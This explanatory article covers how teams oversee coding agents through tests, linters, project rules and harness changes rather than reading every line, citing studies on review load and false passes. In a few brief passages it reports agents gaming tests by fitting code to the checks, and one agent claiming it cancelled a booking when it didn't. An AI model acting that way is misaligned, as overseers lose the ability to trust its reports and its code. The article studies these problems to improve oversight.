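# Steering coding agents through tests, tools and correction instead of reading every line

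## What code review does and why coding agents strain it

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it joins the shared code. Software teams have used some form of it for about fifty years to find mistakes and keep people familiar with their shared code. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and continues until it judges a software task done. Agents now write much of the new code at some companies, and they write it faster than people can read it. Teams therefore have to decide which code a person must still read and what could justify trusting the rest.

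### From request to release

Suppose customers of an online shop complain that the checkout page rejects discount codes typed in lower case. A developer, or an agent following a developer's instructions, edits a copy of the shop's code to fix the problem. The lines that a proposed change adds, removes or alters are called a diff. This diff might have six lines, two in the function that compares discount codes and four in a new test that enters a code in lower case and checks that the discount is applied.

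The author then opens a pull request, which submits the proposed change for checks and approval before it joins the shared code. The author includes a note on what changed and why. Opening the pull request usually starts the checks, which are automatic tests that the work passes or fails. A unit test runs one small piece of the program on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. A type checker looks for places where the code uses the wrong kind of data, such as a word where it needs a number. A security scan searches for patterns that attackers are known to exploit.

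Colleagues also look at the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how a review usually proceeds. The change's author or a software tool picks the reviewers, who attach comments to particular lines. The author answers or revises, and they continue until the reviewers accept the change or someone abandons it. Line-by-line review means that a person reads the whole diff before approving it.

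Approval lets the change merge into the shared code, but customers may not see it yet. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Meta release new code in stages, starting with a small trial deployment. They watch the logs as it spreads and roll it back if something breaks. Reading the diff is therefore one of several safeguards, but it is the only step in this process where a second person reads the code itself and checks whether it does what the requester intended.

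### What review has been for

Code review began as a much heavier process, the formal inspection that programmers at IBM had been using and that Michael Fagan described in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). A good team had four members: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. Each member studied the material alone before the meeting, where a reader, usually the coder, talked the others through every piece of logic. The meeting's only aim was to find errors, and Fagan told participants not to look for solutions or redesign anything during it. Afterwards, the coder fixed the errors and the moderator checked that all of them had been resolved.

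Inspections were slow. Fagan recommended a pace of about 150 lines of code an hour and sessions of no more than two hours, because teams found fewer errors after that. A complete inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours. But inspections caught errors early, and by Fagan's figures an error cost 10 to 100 times less to fix near its origin than late in the project. Programmers at the insurer Aetna inspected the design and code of a business program of 4,439 statements and caught 82% of all the errors found by the end of its first six months in use.

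Fagan also wanted the results to change how programmers wrote the next batch of code. Moderators sorted errors by type and kept running totals. If the first 5% of a product's modules showed an unusual number of one kind of error, managers could look for the cause in the way the team worked and remove it before the rest reached inspection. So code review was meant from the start to correct the process as well as the product.

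The software developer Kent Beck recalls in *Party of One for Code Review!* that hardly anyone did inspections because they were too much work. He says teams dropped the formality but kept Fagan's central insight that other people see problems the author cannot. By the 2010s, code review was usually a short exchange of comments in an online tool.

Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), studied this lighter form at Microsoft. They observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the leading motive, ranked first by 44% of the programmers. Code improvement followed closely, which means making code more readable and consistent, or deleting unused parts, without affecting whether the program works. Programmers also valued review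 because a colleague might know a better solution, and because author and reviewer learn from each other, which the literature calls knowledge transfer. Review also keeps the team aware of changes, so that nobody can alter the program in secret, and spreads ownership of the code, so that more than one person knows each part.

Reviewers' comments did not match that ranking. Only 78 of the 570 comments (14%) concerned defects, the fourth most common of nine categories. Code improvements were the most common, with 165 comments (29%), followed by questions and answers about what a change meant. Of the defect comments, 65 pointed out logic errors, mostly simple ones such as a case the author had overlooked, and five concerned security.

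The 14% figure, often cited in writing about AI and code review, needs careful interpretation. Bacchelli and Bird drew their comments from 200 discussion threads with at least two comments each, so the sample leaves out every remark that the code's author dealt with without replying. A count of comments also gives a serious bug the same weight as a badly chosen name. Bacchelli and Bird found just 12 comments specifically on knowledge transfer, although the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, describes the other comments as being about teaching, sharing context, suggesting better approaches and keeping team norms. They had expected such a social benefit to leave few written traces. The figure does support the narrower claim that written review comments identify fewer defects, and shallower ones, than the people doing the reviews expect.

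Bacchelli and Bird attributed the shortfall to the difficulty of understanding code changes. Reviewers told them that the hardest part of the job was working out the reason for a change, and the surveyed programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, chiefly deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. A reviewer new to the code can still comment on its formatting. Bacchelli and Bird concluded, at a time when people wrote the code and could explain it, that teams take a risk when they rely on review for quality assurance.

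### Why agents strain it

Review kept pace for decades because of an unplanned difference in speed. As Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026), a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent can write a thousand lines in less time than it takes to read a paragraph. At Fagan's pace, reviewing those lines would keep four people in meetings for almost seven hours, after each had spent eight hours preparing. Modern reviewers are far less thorough, but they don't read any faster.

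Adams and colleagues report that the amount of code in each diff merged by a person at Meta rose by 105.9% over one year. The number of diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and they attribute more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. If both figures describe the same body of work, each developer was submitting about three times as much code for review as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. Their paper presents Meta's system for automatically reviewing low-risk changes, so they had a reason to stress the shortage of reviewers.

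The growth is steeper at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged there. The company adds that lines of code measure quantity and that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The figure overstates the load on reviewers less, because every merged line adds to the code to be reviewed, however little it adds to productivity. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

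Two very large technology companies might be unusual, but a broader sample points the same way. The economists Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, which let them compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. Agents raised coding productivity, and then much of the gain stalled in review. Review times grew, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the figures from a November revision of the study, which covers 655 firms:

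| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Completed work items | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams under pressure from a review queue approve changes without really looking, but withdrew the claim after reading the study, because reviewers at these firms were sending more work back. Woodruff cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is weak evidence about serious outages. *Agentic Code Review* relays contrary evidence from Faros, a company that sells into this market. In Faros's figures, the number of pull requests merged with no review at all rose by 31.3%,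 while the median review took several times as long as before. Both can happen at once if reviewers work harder on the changes they reach while others go through unread. The 31.3% rise is given without a starting point, so readers can't tell from it how common unread merges have become.

Hiring more reviewers would help less than it seems, because the amount of useful review depends on how many people understand each part of a system, and newcomers need time to learn it. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the revised study. That fits what Bacchelli and Bird heard at Microsoft thirteen years ago.

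Automated reviewers, which are models that examine a proposed change and report defects, have not removed the pressure either. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume, though this is a correlation, and the most overloaded developers may be the most likely to use such tools. Developers also complained that some authors submit an agent's work without taking proper responsibility for it, which leaves the reviewer to do the author's checking as well. Among the 322 who answered questions on how their reviewing had changed, 71% said that it had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Half said that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to write code, one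 of the purposes on the 2013 list, while 28% disagreed.

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from any finding that human review is overloaded. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said that pull requests had grown. Review cycles had slowed for 38% and sped up for 25%. Most respondents (82%) said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, but much of this review is partial reading. Fifty-eight percent said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11%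 said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Teams seldom have rules to direct this reading, since 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look.

Some of the strain predates agents. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) cites a 2016 Microsoft study in which only 26% of developers said they always described their changes in detail, and argues that teams neglected small, well-explained changes long before AI made that neglect a bigger problem. Better habits would shorten the review queue. But the median pull request has grown by 64% in data from Houck's own company, DX, and better descriptions won't give reviewers enough time to read the extra code.

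Some researchers, including Monperrus in *The End of Code Review* (2026), conclude that mandatory human review should end. Osmani, who acknowledges helping to build a coding tool, makes a more limited proposal. Every change would still need some review and a person responsible for the decision to ship it, but that person would not need to read every line. The reviewer would instead work on the agent's instructions, its tools and tests, and the corrections it carries into the next task.

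## How a reviewer changes an agent's behaviour through its working loop

A coding agent works in a cycle in which a model proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. A person can influence this cycle at several points, most of which don't involve reading the finished code.

In the online shop example, a developer asks an agent to write a function that refunds customers who return goods. The function sends a refund request to the company that handles the shop's card payments. It works, but sometimes the payment company sends the money and its reply gets lost. The shop's server then repeats the request, and the function refunds the customer a second time.

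### The inner loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs the cycle within a single task. Applied to the refund function, the steps are:

1. Codex assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will receive. It includes general instructions, a list of available tools, the permissions in force, any rules saved with the project and, at the end, the developer's request.
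2. The model responds with either a message to the developer or a tool call, which is a request for a specific action. The first tool call might be to open the shop's existing payment code.
3. Codex carries out the action and adds the result, here the contents of the file, to the end of the prompt.
4. Codex sends the longer prompt to the model, which responds with another tool call. It might write the function and then run the tests. If a test fails, the failure message becomes part of the next prompt, and the model can respond with a correction.
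5. The loop ends when the model responds with a message and no tool call.

The loop can run for hundreds of tool calls, and its stopping rule doesn't require the work to be correct. Each of the shop's existing tests makes one refund request and checks that one payment goes out. They all pass, so the model reports that the function is finished.

Ordinary use of an agent does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds. The model doesn't retain the conversation either. According to Bolin, each request from Codex is independent of earlier ones, so Codex sends the whole history every time. When the history approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. If the developer explains the double payment on Monday, a new session on Tuesday won't include the explanation unless someone has saved it where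 the agent will find it. When people say that an agent has "learned" from a correction, they mean that its prompt has changed, or the tools, tests and code around it.

### Where a person can act

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers worked. The developers oversaw their agents by setting limits and standing instructions in advance, planning tasks with them, watching them run, and reviewing the results.

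The developer can prevent the double payment most easily before the work starts, by telling the agent in one sentence that the same refund request may arrive twice and must be paid only once. But the developer has to think of this case first. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, makes the general point in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) that no check can establish that software is correct if nobody specified what it should do. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed struggled to judge how much detail an agent needed, because much of what it lacked seemed too obvious to write down.

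Many of them therefore asked for a plan first and corrected it before any code existed. If the plan for the refund function had no step for recognising repeats, a reviewer could spot the omission in a few lines of English. This helps only if someone reads the plan, and in the talk *Harness Engineering*, OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo warns that approving an unread plan can lock an agent into bad instructions. Even a carefully read plan describes only what the agent is supposed to do, yet several interviewees treated a good plan as evidence of good code.

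Few of the developers watched their agents work. One found that giving an agent new directions halfway through did not get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Automatic checks are better suited to correcting an agent mid-task because their output goes straight into the next prompt. For example, a linter scans code for patterns that a team has banned. Its error messages usually identify only the problem, but a team can write them to explain the fix too. The model then receives the advice while it is working on the flagged code, when an instruction from the start of a long session may have dropped out of the prompt.

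Comments made after the work is done can be more specific, since the reviewer has real code to comment on. But they also create a lot of work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review everything again after each round, because the agent might have changed other parts while fixing the one they pointed out. A comment also applies to only one task. To affect later tasks, the person has to change the harness, meaning the tools, instructions, permissions and tests around the model. This is the outer loop, in which the person sees how the agent did, changes the harness, and sees how the agent does next time. Böckeler recommends doing this whenever a problem happens more than once, but a fault that gives away money justifies it the first time.

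### Four responses to the double refund

Suppose a customer reports that a refund was paid twice. The developer could simply have the agent fix the refund function, usually by attaching a reference number to each refund so that the payment company ignores a second request with the same number.

The reviewer can also add a test for repeated requests. The test replaces the payment company with a stand-in that accepts the payment but doesn't reply. It then sends the request again and checks that only one payment went out.

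The developer could also route all payments through one shared piece of code that requires a reference number, and add a linter rule that rejects any other code that contacts the payment company. The rule's error message would name the shared code to use.

Finally, the developer could make it a project rule that every operation that moves money must be safe to repeat, and write the rule in the instruction file the agent reads at the start of each session.

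| Response | What it prevents next time | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the line | Double payments from this function as it now stands | A later edit brings the fault back, or a new function repeats it |
| Add a test for repeated requests | Later edits that bring the fault back into this function | A new payment function has no such test |
| Block direct payment calls | New code that pays without a reference number | New code creates a fresh number for each attempt, so a repeat looks like a new refund |
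| Add a project rule | Some related faults that no check covers, such as loyalty points credited twice | The agent does not follow the rule, and nothing reports it |

Combining rules and checks makes sense because they fail in different ways. Böckeler points out that with only rules, nobody finds out whether the rules worked, and with only checks, the agent keeps making the same mistake and then repairing it.

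Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an April 2026 interview with Lopopolo, describes a similar real case. A service at OpenAI set off an alert because part of the code lacked a timeout, a limit on how long a program waits for a reply. Lopopolo told Codex to add the timeout and, in the same message, to update the team's reliability document to require one for every network call. Agents could then use the document to write tests or review other changes. One of the interviewers objected that a rule written after a single incident applies to every later case, including those its author never considered. The shop could easily make that mistake by allowing only one refund per order, which would stop the double payments but also refuse a customer who returns two items from the same order a week apart. Lopopolo replied that the team's prompts allow agents to push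 back, which helps only if the agent recognises the exception.

### OpenAI's experiment

In a blog post also titled *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes the best-known attempt to rely on the outer loop. Over five months from late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI built an internal product without writing any of its code by hand. Codex wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and the team's own tools. Three engineers did most of the team's work, and the team later grew to seven. By February 2026 they had merged about 1,500 pull requests, the code was about a million lines long, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product.

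The engineers chose what to build, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria for the software, and checked the outcomes. When Codex failed at something, they asked what it was missing and had Codex build it. For instance, testing by hand became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, so the engineers set Codex up to start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and search its logs. They also divided the code into fixed layers and used linters to reject dependencies that ran in a forbidden direction. The linters' error messages included repair instructions for Codex.

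People could review pull requests but did not have to, and agents did almost all of the reviewing. Codex checked its own changes, requested reviews from other agents and revised the changes until those agents approved them. It often merged the result itself. Lopopolo told Latent Space that by April most human review happened after the merge. The team had instructed the reviewing agents to favour merging and raise only the more serious problems, because the agent writing the code had been accepting every comment and some reviews never ended.

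Quality slipped as Codex copied patterns already in the code, including bad ones, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down the principles behind their corrections and had agents scan the code for violations and propose repairs. People could review most of these repairs in under a minute.

The experiment is good evidence that a team can build a large, usable product while reading little of its code. It is much weaker evidence that this works better than ordinary review, because it covers one internal product and no comparison team built the same thing another way. The team estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. Lopopolo also told Latent Space that the first month and a half went ten times slower than working alone. If both estimates are right, the remaining three and a half months went about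 14 times faster than hand-writing, which is possible but based entirely on the team's own judgement.

Later figures also need care. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a podcast page from a company that sells tools for coding agents, reports that the team went from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week to 70, but the February post gives 3.5 per day. At 3.5 a week, even seven engineers working from the start would have merged only about 540 in five months, not 1,500. If the daily figure is right, output per engineer rose three- or fourfold rather than twentyfold.

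The more serious gap is in the evidence that the software worked. In an earlier memo, *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) observes that OpenAI's account is almost entirely about keeping the code tidy and doesn't explain how the team verified the product's behaviour. Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The criticism about verification is slightly too strong, since Lopopolo describes Codex reproducing bugs in the running application and recording videos of the fixes. But the post gives no count of bugs or outages, so readers can't tell how often this failed. Lopopolo cautions against expecting the same results without similar investment, and adds that nobody yet knows how such code will hold up over years. Böckeler doubts that fitting a harness to an older, less orderly codebase would always be worth the effort.

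The team also let changes merge with few blocking checks because mistakes were easy to correct afterwards. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible where agents produce less code. The harm a mistake can do matters at least as much as the amount of code. A broken button in an internal tool can wait for the next fix, but a shop that has paid a thousand customers twice still has to ask for the money back after the bug is fixed.

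OpenAI has since extended the approach with Symphony, which gives every open task its own agent and leaves people to "review the results", according to the announcement quoted by OODA Loop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* reports that some teams merged 500% more pull requests in their first three weeks with it, which again measures output, not quality. Anthropic also relies on a heavy harness. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than human-written code, and that the company enforces this with linters, tests, automated reviews and daily runs of programs that try to break the software.

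### In, on and outside the loop

Kief Morris (2026), a colleague of Böckeler's at Thoughtworks, offers terms for these ways of working in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*. He separates the "why loop", in which people turn an idea into working software and revise the idea, from the "how loop", which produces the code, tests and designs along the way. People always run the why loop, and the three positions describe where they stand in relation to the how loop.

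A person outside the loop says what the software should do and leaves the rest to the agent. At the shop, a developer outside the loop would learn of the double payment from a customer and tell the agent to make it stop. A person in the loop inspects each piece of code before it goes further. If the code is unsatisfactory, they fix it themselves, for example by correcting the refund function. A person on the loop builds and maintains the harness. When the agent produces something unsatisfactory, they change the harness that produced it by adding the test, the blocking tool or the rule.

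Morris favours working on the loop over staying outside or inside it. Staying outside is a mistake, Morris argues, because agents, like people, take longer to change messy code, and the owner pays for that time. Staying inside makes people the bottleneck. Software teams had a similar problem when they handed finished code to separate testers, and they became faster and more reliable once developers ran tests as they worked. Morris expects agents to benefit in the same way from checking their own work. Morris argues by analogy, without measurements, and the argument holds only if the agent's checks are as good as the reviewer they replace.

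The assumption matters more in the next stage that Morris describes, where agents evaluate the results, recommend changes to their own harness and score each recommendation for risk and benefit. People might let recommendations with certain scores take effect automatically. Morris concedes that this could look a lot like people standing outside the loop.

Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding* proposes that an engineer pick three complex pull requests at random each week and read them closely, chiefly to find out what the checks are missing. People who steer by dashboards and test results need an accurate picture of what the agents are doing, and that picture goes out of date. The article's example is code that passes every test but stores its data in a way that will become slow as the system grows. The engineer then changes the harness to catch that kind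 of problem.

### Ronacher's reservations

Armin Ronacher, a programmer involved in building a coding agent called Pi, is less comfortable with the distance that loops create. *The Coming Loop* (2026) considers systems in which the agent reports that it is finished and another program decides whether to accept that or send it back to work. In Ronacher's experience, these systems succeed at translating programs between languages, searching for faster code, scanning for security flaws and doing research. Most of these tasks either transform existing code or produce something that nobody intends to keep. Ronacher has had little success using such systems for code meant to last.

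The main complaint is that models respond to a failure by adding a defence where it appeared, when a better design would make the failure impossible. An agent told about the double payments might make the function skip any refund that matches one from the previous minute. The test for repeated requests would pass, but a customer who returned two identical shirts would get only one refund, and a request repeated after two minutes would still pay twice. Reference numbers remove the cause of the problem. Ronacher argues that repetition makes this worse, because each pass adds another small defence and the system gets harder to understand while appearing more robust. Better harnesses can counter some of this. For example, the OpenAI team has a written principle that agents should check data where it enters the system, so that later code can rely on its form.

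Ronacher's other reservations are harder to address with a better linter. He wants to be able to explain what a system does, under pressure and without asking a machine. When one program reports that the work is done and another evaluates the report, the person is left passing messages between them. A team that depends on agents to understand its own code is also in trouble if it loses access to them or can no longer afford them. In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), Ronacher adds that machines cannot be held accountable, so people need to be able to understand what machines produce. One way to keep that possible is to accept less code, as the Pi project does by automatically closing pull requests from contributors who aren't already trusted.

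Ronacher argues from personal experience and admits that the view is partly a matter of taste. But Ronacher and Morris disagree less than it first appears. In *The Friction Is Your Judgment* (2026), Ronacher and Cristina Poncela Cubeiro recommend clear boundaries in the code, mechanical checks and focused human review, most of which Morris would recognise as work on the loop. Ronacher and Morris differ on whether someone must still understand the resulting code. Ronacher also expects loops to spread regardless, because attackers and competitors will use them.

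### How experienced developers keep control

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied how professionals use coding agents in practice. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting an agent's code without carefully reviewing it. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience use agents for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers chose, then interviewed them. They also emailed 4,141 GitHub users active around AI projects and analysed survey responses from 99 experienced developers.

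All 13 developers controlled the work in some way. The 11 who were building new features either wrote the plan or revised one the agent drafted. They also gave the agent a few steps at a time. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once, and the typical developer asked for about two steps per prompt. Lopopolo, by contrast, reports single runs of more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

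Most of the developers both steered their agents and read the code. Nine of the 13, all working in areas they knew, carefully reviewed every change. Three others, all on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code and instead watched the agent's decisions and tried out the program. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations. Worryingly, the people who skipped reading were those who knew the area least. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers similarly tended to trust an agent when they did not know the programming language or library it was using.

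Developers in the survey wanted to stay more involved in complex work and business logic than in simple tasks. Respondents who mentioned small, simple tasks called agents suitable for them by 33 to 1, and those who mentioned writing tests did so by 19 to 2. For complex tasks the count was 3 to 16, and for business logic or work that needs specialist knowledge it was 2 to 15. Nobody said an agent could replace human decisions. The refund function is short, but it is business logic that moves money, so many of these developers would probably have read every line.

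Huang and colleagues describe how developers worked, but they did not test whether such close control was necessary or produced better software, and they recruited survey respondents who were likely to favour AI. They acknowledge that agents have since improved and may need less line-by-line review, but they expect production software to still need human supervision. Better models can explain only part of the contrast with OpenAI's team, because that team started in the same month as the study and with GPT-5, which several of the observed developers were also using. OpenAI's team also had an empty codebase, months to build a harness and a product whose faults were easy to fix. Few teams with an existing payment system can count on those conditions.

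## Tests and other automatic checks as steering signals

An agent working in its loop can correct only the faults that its checks reveal. A person who no longer reads every line therefore relies on those checks both to steer the agent while it works and to decide whether to accept the result.

### What each check detects

If the refund function passes the amount as text where the payment code needs a number, a type checker gives the agent the file, the line and a message such as "expected a number, got text". It works without running the program, so it is quick and covers code that no test runs. For these reasons, *Agent Harness Engineering*, an article on Osmani's website, recommends adding one to the agent's loop when the agent keeps "finishing" broken code. But a type checker won't catch a refund of £40 when the shop owes the customer £20, because both amounts are valid numbers.

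A linter, such as the one enforcing the shop's rule against direct payment calls, also checks code without running it. It reports the line that breaks the rule and the team's advice, but it can't detect whether new code supplies the same reference number on both attempts, because that depends on what happens when the program runs.

For the repeated refund request, a unit test might output "expected 1 payment, got 2" and the line where it failed. The test catches wrong behaviour that the type checker and linter miss, but only for inputs somebody thought to include. The function can also pass the test and still fail for customers if the test's stand-in for the payment company behaves differently from the real one.

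An end-to-end test operates the whole application as a customer would. It might return a pair of shoes in a trial copy of the shop and report "expected £20 refunded, found £40". That message shows the harm but not which part of the program caused it, and the test would miss the double refund entirely if every reply arrived during the run. End-to-end tests are good at catching faults that arise between parts. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system and a compiler written entirely by AI. Starting up the whole system exposed defects that none of the compiler tools' own tests covered. The paper also warns that code which both writes and reads its own data gets consistent results even when it is wrong, and recommends comparing results with software the agent did not write.

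If the refund function pasted a customer's text straight into a database query, a security scan would report the line and the type of weakness. It would probably miss a fault specific to the shop, such as letting any customer request a refund on someone else's order, because code that lacks a permission check can look ordinary. Tests of whether the program works don't fill this gap. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) found that agents using leading models wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark built from real projects.

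Finally, the agent can run the program, use it and read its logs, as OpenAI's team arranged for Codex. A log might show two payments for one order, thirty seconds apart, even if nobody had written a test for that. Unlike a test, a log doesn't pass or fail, so the agent has to recognise that something is wrong, and it can't find events that the program doesn't log. Still, a record of what the program did is better evidence than the agent's own account. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models write checks for agents' tasks. Where possible, those checks compare the database before and after the work, and the comparison overrides the agent's messages, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking when it didn't.

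### Why a specific message helps

A failure message such as "Expected 1 payment, got 2 after a repeated request" helps the model find a fault because it rules out most of the places the fault could be, whereas a bare "failed" shows only that the fault exists.

The measured benefit of showing a model the output of failing tests is modest. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) gave two models 394 faulty Python functions and one attempt to repair each. With test output, GPT-4o repaired 60.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66.6%, compared with 57.5% and 62.5% when they were told only "The code is wrong. Please fix it." GPT-4o's gain came entirely from the harder of the two task sets, where its success rate rose from 35.7% to 42.1%. In a smaller trial on Java with another model, test output gave no significant advantage. These models are now old, and a model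 can often find the fault in a short function by rereading the code. Test output plausibly helps more in a large program, where there is far more code to search, but this experiment can't confirm that.

Specific messages can also direct the model to the wrong problem. In the same replication, reports from a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style did worse than the bare request to fix the code, by 3.4 points for GPT-4o and 6.6 for Claude. An example in the original study, *FeedbackEval* (2025), suggests why. A function call had one argument too many, and the model removed it when given the test output, which identified the mismatch. The other tool's report flagged unused arguments instead, and the model cleaned those up but left the error in place.

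A message that only describes a symptom also doesn't give the agent knowledge it lacks. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), a model added error handling to existing programs, with up to four rounds of repair based on compiler and test errors. Given five tries at each task, it succeeded at least once on 84% of tasks, and on 96% when the prompt also contained relevant context from the project. Without that context, further rounds of repair helped less and less. The agent can't learn from "Got 2 payments" that the payment company ignores a second request with the same reference number, so the shop's developers should put that fact in the failure message.

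### How much of the accepted work is wrong

A false pass occurs when a check accepts work that is wrong. The share of accepted work that is wrong depends on the agent as well as the check. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, t the probability that right work passes, and f the probability that wrong work passes. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Dividing the wrong part by the total accepted gives:

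share of accepted work that is wrong = (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the shop's tests accept all correct work (t = 1) and a tenth of wrong work (f = 0.1). If an agent gets 60% of its tasks right, then out of 1,000 changes the tests accept all 600 correct ones and 40 of the 400 wrong ones, so 6.25% of the 640 accepted changes are wrong. On harder tasks, where the agent gets only 10% right, the same tests accept all 100 correct changes and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 47% of the accepted changes are wrong. A team that trusts the tests because they worked well on routine changes can be badly misled when it gives the agent something difficult.

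Retrying doesn't lower the share of accepted changes that are wrong if the agent learns nothing from earlier attempts and stops at the first pass. Every attempt has the same probabilities, so a change that passes on a later attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first. At p = 0.1, one attempt per task gets 190 of 1,000 tasks accepted, 90 of them wrongly. Allowing ten attempts gets about 878 accepted, about 416 of them wrongly. The share is still 47%, but the codebase has more than four times as many faulty changes.

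On a mixture of tasks, the share of accepted work that is wrong rises with repeated attempts. Suppose half the tasks are easy (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.1). After one attempt at each task, about 9% of the accepted work is wrong. After ten attempts, about 23% is wrong, because the easy tasks passed early and most of the later passes come from hard ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew at least 200 solutions per task from each of a range of models, accepted those that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and then ran a much more thorough set of tests on the accepted ones. Weaker models had more false passes, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they tried. They also calculated that if a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the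 best limit is five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing is free. When the harm was high enough, it was best not to try. The models are old, but the argument about independent retries doesn't depend on which model makes them.

### When feedback changes the odds

Coding agents read the failure message before they retry. That can raise p, because the agent understands the fault better. It can also raise f, because the agent learns what the test checks and satisfies it without fixing the problem. The agent Ronacher complains about, which adds a defence wherever a failure appeared, does this without intending to deceive, but agents also exploit tests deliberately.

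The table starts from the hard tasks above, where 190 of 1,000 first attempts are accepted. The agent then tries each of the other 810 tasks once more. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| What happens on the second attempt | Accepted in total | Wrong among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same odds as before (p = 0.1, f = 0.1) | 344 | 163 | 47% |
| The message helps the agent find the fault (p = 0.6, f = 0.1) | 708 | 122 | 17% |
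| The agent fits its code to the test (p = 0.1, f = 0.5) | 636 | 455 | 72% |

Useful feedback and fitting code to the tests both greatly increase the number of passes. A dashboard that counts passes would show two successful harness changes, even though one of them filled the code with faults.

The best-known result in favour of feedback comes from LangChain, which makes tools for building and monitoring agents. In *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, Trivedy (2026) reports that LangChain's coding agent rose from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The harness changed, but the model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed the same. Most often, the agent had failed because it wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped. The new harness included instructions to run tests and compare the results with the task rather than with the agent's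 own code. When the agent tried to finish, the harness stopped it and reminded it to verify its work. The harness also counted edits to each file and suggested a new approach after too many, because some runs had tried small variations on the same broken idea ten or more times.

The gain amounts to about 12 more tasks, and it is hard to attribute to particular changes because Trivedy doesn't report what each one contributed. Some had little to do with checking, such as a map of the available files and tools, and warnings about the time limit. The length of the model's reasoning also mattered. With the longest setting throughout, the agent scored only 53.9% because it ran out of time. The team found the failures by studying runs on the benchmark. Trivedy warns against changes that suit only one task, but mentions no test of whether the improvements carried over to separate tasks. The result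 is good evidence that the harness can greatly affect a fixed model's performance, but weaker evidence that any particular check helps.

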